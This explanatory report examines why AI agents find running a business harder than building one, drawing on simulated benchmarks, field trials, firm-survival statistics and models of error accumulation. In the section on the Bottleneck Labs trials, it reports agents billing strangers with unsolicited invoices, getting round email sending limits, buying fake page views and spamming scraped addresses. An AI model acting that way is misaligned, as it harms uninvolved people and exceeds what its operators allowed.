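# Why operating a business is harder for AI agents than building one, and where long runs break down

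## What it means to build a business and to operate one

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly uses software tools to pursue a goal a person has given it. Within a few days, it can write a working program, put up a website or open an online shop. Since 2025, researchers have also put agents in charge of simulated and real businesses to see whether they can keep them going for months. Running a business is a different kind of work from setting one up, and an agent that is good at setting up a business may still run it badly.

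### Model, harness and run

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It retains nothing between calls, so anything it needs from an earlier call must be included in the next input. To act, it writes a *tool call*, which is a request in a fixed format, such as to read the bank balance or send a message to a supplier. An ordinary program carries out the request and returns the result as text. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes between workflows and agents. In a workflow, programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance and the model fills in each one. In an agent, the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, until it completes the task or reaches a stopping condition such as a maximum number of steps.

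The *harness* is the program around the model that supplies the tools, stores the agent's notes and controls when the model runs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent tests the harness and the model together, so when an agent loses track of a supplier's price in month five, the fault may lie in either.

The *context window* is the text the model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). If something is outside the window, the agent must look it up again. Models recall a given fact less accurately as the window fills, which limits the benefit of a bigger window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this effect context rot. Harnesses therefore limit what the window holds. Some have the model write a summary and start again from it, some delete old tool results, and many let the agent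 keep notes in a file outside the window.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives each agent a simulated merchant account, 100,000 yuan and one calendar year to run up to four online stores. A working day has 600 simulated minutes. Checking the balance takes 10 minutes, opening a store takes 60 and messaging a supplier takes 30, so twenty messages fill a day. Overnight, the program charges the day's costs, turns demand into orders and delivers stock. In the morning, the agent receives the news, the time and a reading of how full its context window is. It also gets a warning if its bank balance no longer covers a day's costs. The agent has to request any other information.

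The context window in this harness holds 128,000 tokens. When the count reaches 120,000, the harness deletes the oldest exchanges until it has freed about 60,000. The agent keeps only what it has written about them in a store of at most 20 notes. Over the year, Claude Opus 4.7 lost about four windows' worth of text this way, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash lost nearly nineteen.

A *run* is one trial of an agent, from its start to its end or collapse. The same model can act differently each time it attempts the same task, so testers repeat runs. They also check the state that a run leaves behind, as well as the agent's own account of it. In an example from Anthropic, an agent reports in its last message that a flight is booked, and the tester needs to check whether the database holds a reservation.

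### Work that ends and work that doesn't

A *build* is work that ends when a specified thing exists and passes its checks. *Operation* is work that keeps a thing serving its purpose for as long as it is in use.

Many of the best-known agent tests measure building in this sense, even when the task is a repair. In SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic describes as one of two widely used coding benchmarks, the agent gets a problem report from a public software project. Its solution passes if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. The score doesn't depend on what happens to the software afterward.

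Management textbooks make nearly the same distinction. In Oguz's *Introduction to Project Management*, a project is temporary and ends when it meets its goals or is abandoned, while operations have no end date. In his example, creating a payroll system is a project, and the project team hands the system over once the client accepts it. Using it to pay salaries every month is an operation. Modifying it later is a new project with a new team.

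That last step doesn't carry over well to agents. Oguz can describe operations as repetitive, with the same processes giving the same results, because he treats every change as a separate project that somebody else will start. An agent running a shop alone has to notice that a change is needed, decide what to change and make the change while customers are still ordering. Operation as defined above therefore includes change, and each change, taken alone, is a small build.

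Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, has a more exact version of the distinction, and Fan and colleagues use it to sort benchmarks for agents. An *episodic* task has a terminal state: the agent meets the goal, or fails, and the episode is over. A *continuing* task has none, and the score accumulates for as long as the agent acts. Write $R_t$ for the reward at step $t$, which for a shop might be the profit on day $t$. In an episodic task the agent should make the total

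$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T$$

as large as possible, where $T$ is the last step. A continuing task has no $T$, and the plain sum may grow without limit, so the usual move is to shrink later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0$, only today's profit counts. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per day, a yuan that arrives 180 days from now is worth about a sixth of one that arrives today, and with $\gamma = 0.999$, about five sixths. A language model that runs a shop gets its goal in words, not as a value of $\gamma$. But its owner wants the sixth month to matter almost as much as this week, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ close to 1.

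The two kinds of task also differ in whether one can start again. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reserves episodic tasks for environments that allow a reset, where rewards beyond the reset point do not matter, as in a video game. Continuing tasks suit environments without one. This changes what a given level of skill is worth. Suppose an agent succeeds at some job three times in four, each attempt independent of the others. An owner who can make three attempts and keep one that works will get a working result with probability $1 - 0.25^3$, about 98%. An owner who needs all three to succeed will be satisfied with probability $0.75^3$, about 42%. The first owner is having a website built and can bin the bad versions. The second needs three good days of trading in a row. Anthropic recommends the stricter measure for agents that deal with customers.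 (Real trading days are not independent, since a bad one leaves its damage in the accounts.)

A long task can still be episodic. Fan and colleagues classify one benchmark as episodic even though its tasks last 12 to 72 hours. A model's "time horizon" also measures tasks that finish. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

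### A lamp shop in its first and sixth months

Suppose an agent gets the job of opening a small online shop that sells desk lamps. Before opening day it has to:

- choose the lamps, find a wholesaler and agree on a price;
- put up a website with a page for each lamp;
- connect a payment link and make a test purchase;
- write the delivery terms and the returns policy;
- buy the first stock and set retail prices.

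Each item in the build can be checked immediately or almost immediately, for example by loading a page or making a test payment. Once every item passes, the shop is finished.

In the sixth month there is no such list. The agent has to work out what belongs on it from whatever has happened, for instance this:

| What happens | First sign of it | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler raises the price of the best-selling lamp | A line in an invoice | Adaptation: a new retail price, another supplier, or a different lamp |
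| The payment link stops working on some phones | Fewer orders, and no error message | Monitoring, then repair |
| A parcel arrives from a customer to whom the shop promised a refund in month four | A name on a label | Memory |
| Demand for lamps falls as the days get longer | Fewer orders | Monitoring, then adaptation |

*Monitoring* means comparing the business's actual state with its expected state without being asked. *Adaptation* means changing the plan when conditions have changed. *Repair* means restoring something that used to work, ideally without breaking anything else. *Memory* here covers the rules, promises and past results that are relevant to a decision but left the context window long ago.

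The jobs are hard to separate in practice. A broken payment link and a seasonal dip look the same in the sales figures but need different responses. If an agent cuts prices when the payment link is broken, it loses margin on the customers who can still pay and leaves the link broken. To tell the two problems apart, it has to check something it wasn't instructed to check, such as how many visitors reach the payment page and leave.

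Operating a business also involves *delayed feedback*. A test payment gives a result in seconds, but an agent that orders forty more lamps may not learn for weeks whether the order was wise, and by then the effects of its other actions are mixed in. In the simulated market of Fan and colleagues, one 40-unit order of an accessory costs 2,447 yuan on the day the agent places it and brings in its first cash on day 16.

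Most of an operator's daily work is routine. In the same benchmark, shipping orders, moving to the next day, withdrawing revenue and listing stock made up 71.8% of all tool calls by the 18 models. Price changes made up 0.66%, and use of the note store 2.1%. These shares don't prove neglect by themselves, since one call can reprice many products. Still, nine of the models averaged fewer than three pricing calls in a year of seasons, promotions and storms, which is too few to suggest careful management.

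### Simulated businesses and field trials

What researchers know about agents as operators comes partly from simulations and partly from field trials with real money.

In a simulation the customers, suppliers and calendar are all software, so a tester can run the same year again with the same model or a different one. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs, a company that puts agents in charge of businesses, in which each model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The headline score is an average over five runs. *MerchantBench* (2026) pairs eight models with two harnesses, at three runs per pairing, over 365 simulated days of online selling. It also gives the task to three people who had never run an online shop, who are a less reliable comparison, and to a *rule-based baseline*, a fixed program without a language model. If the baseline earns as much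 as the agent, the agent's judgement has added nothing to earnings.

Fan and colleagues go furthest in controlling conditions. A fixed formula decides what customers buy, and the few random draws come from one seed that all runs share. Fixed rules set every supplier's price, and a language model supplies only the wording of the supplier's messages. Differences between runs therefore come almost entirely from the agents, and they are large. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished with an average of 702,000 yuan over five runs, but two of the five went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue had settled. Qwen3.7-Max finished its five one-year runs with between 6,290 and 358,790 yuan, so one run is too few to judge the model. Fan and colleagues note that even five runs is a small sample.

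A simulation contains only the problems its designers thought of. The market in *E-Commerce Bench* has fraudulent suppliers, supply shocks and promotions at short notice, but none of its 18 tools is for fixing a broken checkout. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal from it about adaptation and memory, but very little about repair, which has to be studied in software that people keep in use. These benchmarks also cut off a task that would normally continue. *E-Commerce Bench* ends after a simulated year, and its final score counts the money in the bank, in the platform's wallet and in escrow, but not unsold stock. A sensible agent would therefore let its stock run out in December, which would leave a real shop with nothing to sell in January.

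In a field trial, an agent runs a real business instead of one that researchers designed. Anthropic says it moved toward field trials because the economic value of models depends on whether they can work for days or weeks without human help. Andon Labs had built its first vending simulation to measure that, and a real vending business was the next step. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the machine grew into agent-run shops and cafés within a year. One of them is Andon Market in San Francisco, where the owners gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but then got employees' schedules wrong and placed large orders that the shop did not need.

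A field trial can reveal problems that nobody had thought to simulate, such as staff rotas, which are not among the tools in *E-Commerce Bench*. It is much weaker evidence of how often those problems occur or whose fault they are, because there is only one shop and one run, and no way to test another model with the same lease over the same spring. Human staff also do some of the agent's work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves, and an attendant who notices an empty shelf is doing some of the agent's monitoring. Reporters visit the shop because a machine runs it, and some customers probably do too, so its early sales are a poor guide to those of an ordinary boutique.

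It is difficult to say whether operating a business is harder for agents than building one, because a build passes or fails, a shop earns more or less, and there is no common scale for comparing the two. An easier question to answer is what state the lamp shop is in six months after an agent opens it and passes every check on the list. If the shop is in trouble, the agent may have missed the broken payment link, or seen the fall in orders and carried on as before. It may have forgotten the refund, or broken the returns page while fixing the checkout. Or each decision may have looked reasonable on the day, while small errors accumulated in the accounts or the agent gradually came to pursue something other than what its owner had asked for.

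## The argument that operating is harder than building

Starting a company has become easier, at least in software. In The Irish Times, Isabel Greenslade, who co-founded a company that uses AI to review engineering drawings, describes recording a conversation with potential customers about a possible product. Her team gave the recording to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and she says a prototype can be ready two days after such a conversation. Toby Mather, a founder of another AI company, claims his team did 18 months' worth of development in the three months after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025.

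Company registrations point the same way. The article cites an analysis by the data company Beauhurst and the bank NatWest, which counted 28,100 new application-software companies in the UK in the first half of 2026, a rise of 40%. For 2025, ABC Money's *Software Startups Surge 38% As British Business Numbers Reach Eight-year Peak* (2026) gives a rise of 38.4%, to 24,800, in new software development companies, while registrations of all kinds fell by 1.65%. The two counts seem to use different categories, so they don't form one series, but software is clearly growing faster than the rest. In the US, weekly applications to form a business never averaged as many as 80,000 in the 15 years to 2019, and they have almost always exceeded 100,000 since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. That comparison leaves out most of 2020 to 2022, which includes the pandemic, so the rise may have begun before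 ChatGPT appeared.

A registration only records that somebody has started. The argument that agents will do worse afterward has four premises:

1. A build ends in a state that somebody can check, and operation doesn't.
2. An owner can throw away a failed build, while a mistake in operation stays in the business.
3. An operator has to notice events that nobody points out.
4. Developers have mostly trained and tested agents on tasks that finish.

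The conclusion is that an agent that reliably gets a lamp shop to opening day is less reliable at keeping it in good order over the next six months. None of the premises proves this alone. The premises about checking, lasting mistakes and noticing concern the work itself, so they should make operating a business hard for people too, while the premise about training applies only to agents.

### The premises and their objections

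A final check is valuable because an agent can use it without help. The agent writes a page, loads it, reads the error message and tries again until the page works. But an agent running a shop never reaches a point where it can run one last test and stop.

One objection is that this argument makes building seem better defined than it is, and operating less so. Builds have requirements that nobody wrote down, such as a checkout that works on old phones, and an agent can pass every test on its list while missing them. Jimmy Cockerton, another founder in The Irish Times, likes AI prototypes partly because they can feel more finished than they are. That helps in getting early reactions from customers, but it also means that a prototype's appearance is poor evidence that it works. An agent running a business can check its results against the bank balance every day, which is more feedback than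 most builders get.

The objection refutes the premise as worded, but not the narrower claim that an agent learns less from a bad result when operating a business than when building one. A failed test usually identifies the page or function that failed, while a falling bank balance, like the lamp shop's fall in orders, has several possible causes. The balance also leaves out some things that matter, including refunds the shop has promised but not yet paid.

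The premise about mistakes starts from a real difference, which is that mistakes in operating a business are harder to undo than mistakes in building one. An owner who dislikes a website can ask for another. But if the agent has promised free delivery to 200 customers, the owner can't make them forget the promise, and the agent has to account for the delivery cost when it sets next week's prices.

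But an agent that runs a business for months also has months to correct its mistakes. If it sets a wrong price today, it can change it tomorrow and lose only one day's margin, whereas a builder who hands over a faulty website and leaves may never hear about the fault. So even though mistakes last, whether a business gets worse over time depends on whether the agent corrects mistakes faster than it makes them, and on whether it makes a fatal one first. The two GPT-5.5 runs that went bankrupt in *E-Commerce Bench* left the agent little time to learn. An agent also can't correct some mistakes, such as an email already sent to a thousand strangers. And it can correct only the mistakes it finds, so this premise depends heavily on the one about noticing.

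The premise about noticing rests on the fact that an operator, unlike a builder, has no list of requirements to work through. One objection is that very little happens on most days, and most of the tool calls in *E-Commerce Bench* were indeed routine. A programmer can also automate much of the noticing. For example, a program that costs almost nothing to run can count orders every hour and wake the agent when they fall by a third.

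This is a good objection, and the premise needs qualifying because how hard it is to notice a problem depends on the harness as well as the model. Adding an alarm is also a small building task, which is the kind of work agents do well. But the objection has two limits. First, someone has to foresee the problem to set the alarm. Second, the share of routine actions measures how an agent spends its time, which may have little to do with where the business loses money. A shop that packs 99 parcels correctly but misses a dead payment link has done nearly all of its work well, yet it will soon run out of orders.

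As for training, the best-known tests score tasks that finish, and a developer who wants to reward a model automatically will naturally choose tasks with automatic checks. Anthropic had this contrast in mind when it gave a model a small vending business in its office. It called the business "fairly straightforward" and reasoned that a failure would suggest that "vibe management" was not yet the new "vibe coding". (Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary words and letting a model write it.)

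Agents could get better at operating businesses even if the work stays the same. Developers can train models on simulated years of trading, and benchmarks such as *Vending-Bench 2* already score models on such simulations. Some also claim that the gap has closed for simple businesses. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after six months the office vending machine was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that after a year he doubted humans could do much better. He has an interest in making this claim because his company puts agents in charge of businesses, but one would expect agents to catch up first on a business as simple as a vending machine.

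So the premise about training should be dated, because it supports a claim about present agents. But it also depends partly on the nature of the work. A model can be rewarded for a coding task within minutes, and a developer can run the task thousands of times. Six months of real trading gives one result, and nobody can rerun those months. Simulation avoids the delay, but an agent trained in a simulation gets no practice at whatever it leaves out.

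### Builds that resemble operation, and the reverse

The Irish Times reports that Claudio Reiter and Leon Busch, two entrepreneurs based in Helsinki, have put an agent in charge of building an automated biology laboratory. The agent coordinates a budget of roughly $500,000, buys the instruments and instructs the contractors. This counts as building because the job ends when the laboratory exists and passes its checks. But it is closer to running a shop than to writing a program in two respects. If a contractor puts a drain in the wrong place, it stays in the floor, and a supplier may not mention that an instrument will arrive late.

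The case is weak evidence of what agents can do, because the account comes from the founders, the agent has not finished, and it is working from what the founders learned by building two laboratories themselves. But the case does show that some builds have most of the features that are supposed to make operating hard.

A data migration, in which a business moves its records from one system to another, is a less obvious example. Suppose the lamp shop migrates in month five. The job is over when every record has arrived, and the agent can check this by comparing the number of customers and the total of their orders in both systems. But in month four, someone recorded a promised refund in a notes field, which the new system doesn't have. The migration passes the check because the totals match, even though the promise has been lost, and the owner only finds out when the customer's parcel arrives.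 If the shop keeps trading during the move, new orders will reach the old system after the agent has copied it, so the agent also has to keep track of changes to the business while it works.

The opposite case is a vending machine in a world that never changes. The same people want the same drinks every day, and the wholesaler never raises a price. Running the machine counts as operation because the job has no end point. Yet once the agent has found good prices and a restocking rule, it has nothing left to decide, and a short program without a language model could take over. An agent might still do badly by losing its notes or changing a good price for no reason. No real machine operates in such a world, but the case is useful to imagine because any decline would be the agent's own doing.

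The difficulty comes from late and ambiguous feedback, lasting mistakes, and unannounced changes, not from the work having no end. Running a shop for months usually involves all of these, while writing a website usually involves few. If the argument is right, agents should also struggle with large construction projects and do well at operating anything that rarely changes.

### The Bottleneck Labs trials

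In 2026 the research group Bottleneck Labs twice gave agents real money and told them to make a business succeed. The group's *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the first trial, in which an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started with an existing business, an iPhone app called GutCheck with 61 users. The agent was told to grow the business as much as possible in 24 hours, and it had $350, an email address and a Mac mini with administrator access.

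The agent began sensibly by checking the cash, revenue, users, subscriptions and release status, and made several sound changes to the code. It then decided to prioritize growth over engineering, and spent most of the day looking for somewhere to promote the app. Bot detectors blocked it from Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors prevented it from placing ads with Apple and Meta.

In the last 12 hours the agent changed the app's price six times, starting with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and ending with a free app. Changes this frequent left no time to learn how any of the prices affected sales. To raise the user count, the agent also paid $99.50 for a campaign that gave 50 testers an incentive to buy the app. The app finished with 66 users and no new revenue. The headline loss is $447, but the cash balance fell only by the $99.50 spent on the campaign.

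The failure most relevant to operating a business came when Google Chrome used up the Mac's memory and the agent's work stopped for three hours, until the operating system restarted. Bottleneck Labs found no sign in the agent's record that it was aware of the problem. This supports both the premise about noticing and the objection to it, since a simple alarm on memory use could have warned the agent.

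The second trial started from nothing. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents, each running on a different model, got $300, a Mac mini, a bank account, an email address and an account with the payment company Stripe. They had 72 hours, and the prompt told them to make as much money as they could. The results for all seven together were:

| | |
|---|---|
| Tool calls | 27,053 |
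| Emails sent | 2,797 |
| Genuine visitors | 11 |
| Revenue from customers | $0 |
| Money spent from the bank accounts | $359.80 |
| Model usage fees | about $2,800 |

Almost every agent chose to spend most of its time sleeping, which meant waiting without doing anything. The agent running on Meta's Muse model slept for more than 40 hours in a row. etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026), a German trade report on the trial, adds that the same agent had ordered 6,000 fake page views through a free offer. Some waiting is reasonable when a business has no customers, but these agents could have used their three days to look for some.

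The agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 shows how one bad decision can set up the next. It built CodeProbe, a service that audits public software projects, and emailed project owners free reports. When it reached its email provider's sending limit, it paid for a second provider and sent 113 more messages before that provider temporarily blocked the account. It then noticed that Stripe emails customers whenever a business bills them, so it sent 50 invoices to people who had ordered nothing. The invoices ranged from $49 to $599 and totaled $12,350. In its reasoning, the agent described them as a legitimate way around the delivery problem. The product may have been decent. One developer posted that he found it useful, though he did so in exchange for a free audit.

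An agent running on Grok 4.5 took 373 addresses from a thread where people were looking for work and advertised a résumé service to them. When it hit a sending limit, it also sent strangers invoices for $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped the Qwen and Grok runs early and voided every invoice, correcting problems that the agents had not corrected themselves. According to etailment, the group intends to run future trials only in simulation.

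Neither trial proves that agents build well and operate badly. Runs of one or three days are too short for a business to decay, or for an agent to forget a promise it made months earlier. There was no human comparison, and a person with $300 and a weekend might not have earned anything either. The trials mostly tested whether agents could find customers, which a new business has to do before it has much to maintain. Some of the obstacles also had little to do with business judgement. Bot detectors exist to block software, and at one point the GPT-5.6 agent could not use a payment card because the issuing service was broken, a fault that Bottleneck Labs had not adequately tested for. The urgent prompts may also have encouraged spam, though they don't explain why an agent thought billing strangers was acceptable.

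AI models also struggled to find customers in another group's test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where they think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Its scoreboard has listed 15 businesses with working websites, including a seller of same-day funeral programmes. They had made 12 sales between them, and all 15 were losing money. An agent can evidently turn an idea into a business that is open to customers. But neither this benchmark nor the seven-model trial offered much opportunity to test whether an agent could run a business that already had customers.

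### How often new firms close

Businesses run by people also fail after launch. Of the private-sector establishments that opened in the United States in March 2013, 79.6% were still operating a year later and 50.6% after five years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. An establishment is a single place of business, so a chain that closes one branch adds a closure. The rates were 84.2% and 58.3% in retail, and 74.9% and 44.3% in the information sector, which includes software publishing. Axios (2025) gives a similar overall five-year rate, 51.6%, for businesses that opened in the year to March 2019.

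These rates have changed little in three decades. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1-year survival rates for new business establishments by year and location* (2024) covers businesses started from 1994 to 2022 in nine regions. The lowest one-year survival rate in any region was 71.4%, for businesses started in the South Atlantic states in 2008, and the highest was 84.6%. Long before AI agents could run businesses, about a fifth of new ones typically closed in their first year.

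The Office for National Statistics found that 38.4% of UK businesses born in 2019 survived for five years. The British and American rates are not directly comparable. The UK counts businesses that register for sales or payroll tax, and several registrations at one address can distort the figures. The American count dates a business's birth from its first employee, so it leaves out businesses that never employ anyone.

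None of the seven Bottleneck Labs businesses would have been included in the American count, so the statistics can't show whether agents do better or worse than people. The statistics also include closures that aren't failures, since an owner may retire or shut a profitable shop to take a better job. But if an agent's shop closes within a year, that alone isn't evidence of a weakness peculiar to AI, because about one in five human-run businesses also close within their first year.

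If cheaper founding lets people start businesses they have no good way to run, closures could eventually become more common. There is no sign of this yet in the UK. The share of active businesses that closed there fell from 9.9% in 2024 to 9.4% in 2025, according to ABC Money's *UK business births rise to 326,000 as deaths fall to 271,000* (2026). But companies founded with the newest coding agents have had little time to close, and they are a small part of the total.

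The American figures also bear on whether mistakes pile up. Of the businesses born in March 2013, 20.4% closed in their first year. Of those still open at the start of their fifth year, about 8.5% closed during it. Businesses closed less often as they aged, whereas we would expect them to close more often if owners' mistakes simply accumulated. Part of the reason must be that the weakest businesses close first. But the pattern also fits the objection that an operator who stays in business has time to learn and correct mistakes. The equivalent evidence for an agent would be a run in which its decisions in month ten are at least as good as those in month two.

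## How errors accumulate over a long run

An agent that runs the lamp shop for six months takes thousands of steps, and it will get some of them wrong. If one mistake doesn't make the next more likely, we can use simple arithmetic to work out how the harm varies with how often the agent makes and fixes mistakes.

### A run without repairs

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability $p$, that the steps are independent, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. As with the owner who needed three good days of trading in a row, the probabilities multiply, so a run of $n$ steps is flawless with probability

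$$P = p^n.$$

With $p = 0.99$, a run of 100 steps is flawless with probability $0.99^{100}$, about 0.37. For 1,000 steps, the probability is about 1 in 23,000.

The same formula gives the longest run that an agent can complete without a mistake at a chosen success rate $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent that gets each step right with probability $p = 0.99$ has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step run. With $p = 0.999$, it has the same chance of finishing 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point per step therefore makes the feasible run ten times longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) see this as grounds for optimism, because progress can look slow on short tests while the length of work a model can finish is growing fast.

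To have an even chance of completing 2,000 steps without a mistake, an agent would need to average no more than one mistake in about 2,900 steps. But a shop can trade well with one lamp at the wrong price. The formula applies to a build in which every part must work at the final check. In operation, it applies only to mistakes that end the business, such as an order that empties the bank account. If each day carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal mistake, the business survives a year with probability $0.999^{365}$, about 69%.

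### What repair changes

For mistakes that the agent can correct, suppose the shop is either sound or faulty on any given day. A sound shop develops a fault by the next day with probability $e$, and the agent fixes a faulty one with probability $r$. If $f_t$ is the probability that the shop is faulty on day $t$, then

$$f_{t+1} = f_t(1-r) + (1-f_t)e.$$

The first term covers old faults that the agent failed to fix, and the second covers new ones. In the long run the two flows balance and $f$ stops changing, so $fr = (1-f)e$, which gives

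$$f = \frac{e}{e+r}.$$

When $e = 0.02$, one new fault appears for every 50 sound days on average. If $r = 0.5$, a fault lasts two days on average and the shop is faulty on 4% of days. If $r = 0.02$, a fault lasts 50 days on average and the shop is faulty half the time, even though the agent is just as careful. If $r = 0$, every fault is permanent, and the chance that the shop is still sound after $t$ days is $(1-e)^t$, which is the compounding formula again.

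The difference takes time to appear. If the shop starts with no faults, the probability that it is faulty on day $t$ is $f\,(1-(1-e-r)^t)$. For the slow repairer, this probability is 12% after a week, 35% after a month and almost exactly 50% after six months. For the fast repairer, it settles at 4% within days. A trial of one to three days, like those Bottleneck Labs ran, would hardly distinguish between the two agents.

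Avoiding faults and fixing them count equally in the formula, because only the ratio of $e$ to $r$ matters. Halving $e$ or doubling $r$ cuts the slow repairer's share of faulty days from 50% to 33%. But an owner can't move both numbers equally far. Some faults have outside causes, such as a payment company changing its software, so $e$ can't fall to zero however careful the agent is.

The repair rate usually has more room to improve, because an agent can fix only the faults it finds. The rate is $r = dq$, where $d$ is the chance that the agent finds an existing fault on a given day and $q$ is the chance that it then fixes it. Suppose the shop develops one fault in every 50 sound days, and the agent has a 2% chance per day of finding a fault and fixes 90% of those it finds. The shop is then faulty on 53% of days. If the agent fixed every fault it found, that share would fall only to 50%. A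 daily test purchase that raised $d$ to 0.5 would cut it to 4%. To get the same result by avoiding faults, the agent would have to reduce them to one in 1,250 sound days.

This model underestimates failures in one respect, because a real shop has many parts that can fail. If 20 independent parts are each faulty on 4% of days, all 20 work on fewer than half of days.

### Time horizons and half-lives

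METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, has the best-known data on how success falls as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its method. METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take, then has the agent attempt it six times. It fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50% success rate.

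The horizon therefore measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that compounding could explain METR's results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls this a constant hazard. Success then declines like a radioactive sample. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length $t$ is

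$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

Setting this to 0.8 and solving gives

$$T_{80} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\,T_{50} \approx 0.32\,T_{50}.$$

By the same calculation, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. Under the model, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through one day's work has a 25% chance of getting through two. Ord took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

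The measured ratios of 80% to 50% horizons have tended to fall below 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR found that models' 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as their 50% horizons.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a more recent test. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, so a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of at least 5.2 hours. The reported figure is 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), which relays a post by the researcher Ethan Mollick. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore at most 0.19. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model and METR considers measurements above 16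 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Still, the constant-hazard prediction has been too high each time.

Ord has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Hamilton (2026), who refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall:

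$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}.$$

With $k = 1$ the hazard is constant. With $k$ below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model, with the best ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. The formula gives these results for agents and people with the same 50% horizon:

| Value of $k$ | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Success on a task four times the 50% horizon |
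|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 0.32 | 6% |
| 0.6 (typical agent, on Ord's reading) | 0.15 | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 0.05 | 31% |

The ratio for Claude Mythos Preview lies between the first two rows. An owner would probably care more about the 99% horizon, which is far less certain. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, and a Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$ gives about 50 seconds. Ord notes that METR's logistic curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does. The data don't show which is right. METR doesn't report this horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

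The data can't establish Hamilton's interpretation that models get better as a task goes on instead of accumulating errors. They record whether an agent completed each task, and the "falling hazard" comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, not from tracking an agent within a run. Ord had already pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the hazard within each task were constant. The same problem arises with the closure rates of human businesses, which fall with age.

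In METR's tests, an agent running on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a fair coin toss, six attempts at a task would all come out the same way only about 3% of the time. So the attempts can't all be independent and have the same chance of success. The agent has the same weaknesses each time it tries a task, so a fourth attempt helps little if the first three failed because the agent misunderstood a supplier's terms.

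A shop also has no clear place on METR's scale. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split the work. Most of the lamp shop's daily jobs are short, but stock levels and promises connect each day's jobs to the last. A 16-hour horizon suggests that an agent should find the short jobs easy, but it was measured on self-contained tasks and doesn't show how well the agent handles those connections.

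### Self-conditioning

Steps are also not independent, because the earlier output in a language model's context window, including any mistakes, affects what it writes next. Sinha and colleagues tested whether these mistakes make new ones more likely, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

In one experiment, each model had a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The instructions supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so the model could fail only in carrying out the plan. All but the two smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn, but even the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors by turn 15.

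Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, so the formula $p^n$ with a fixed $p$ doesn't fit. The growing length of the text or the past mistakes might have caused the drop. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length had an effect by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased.

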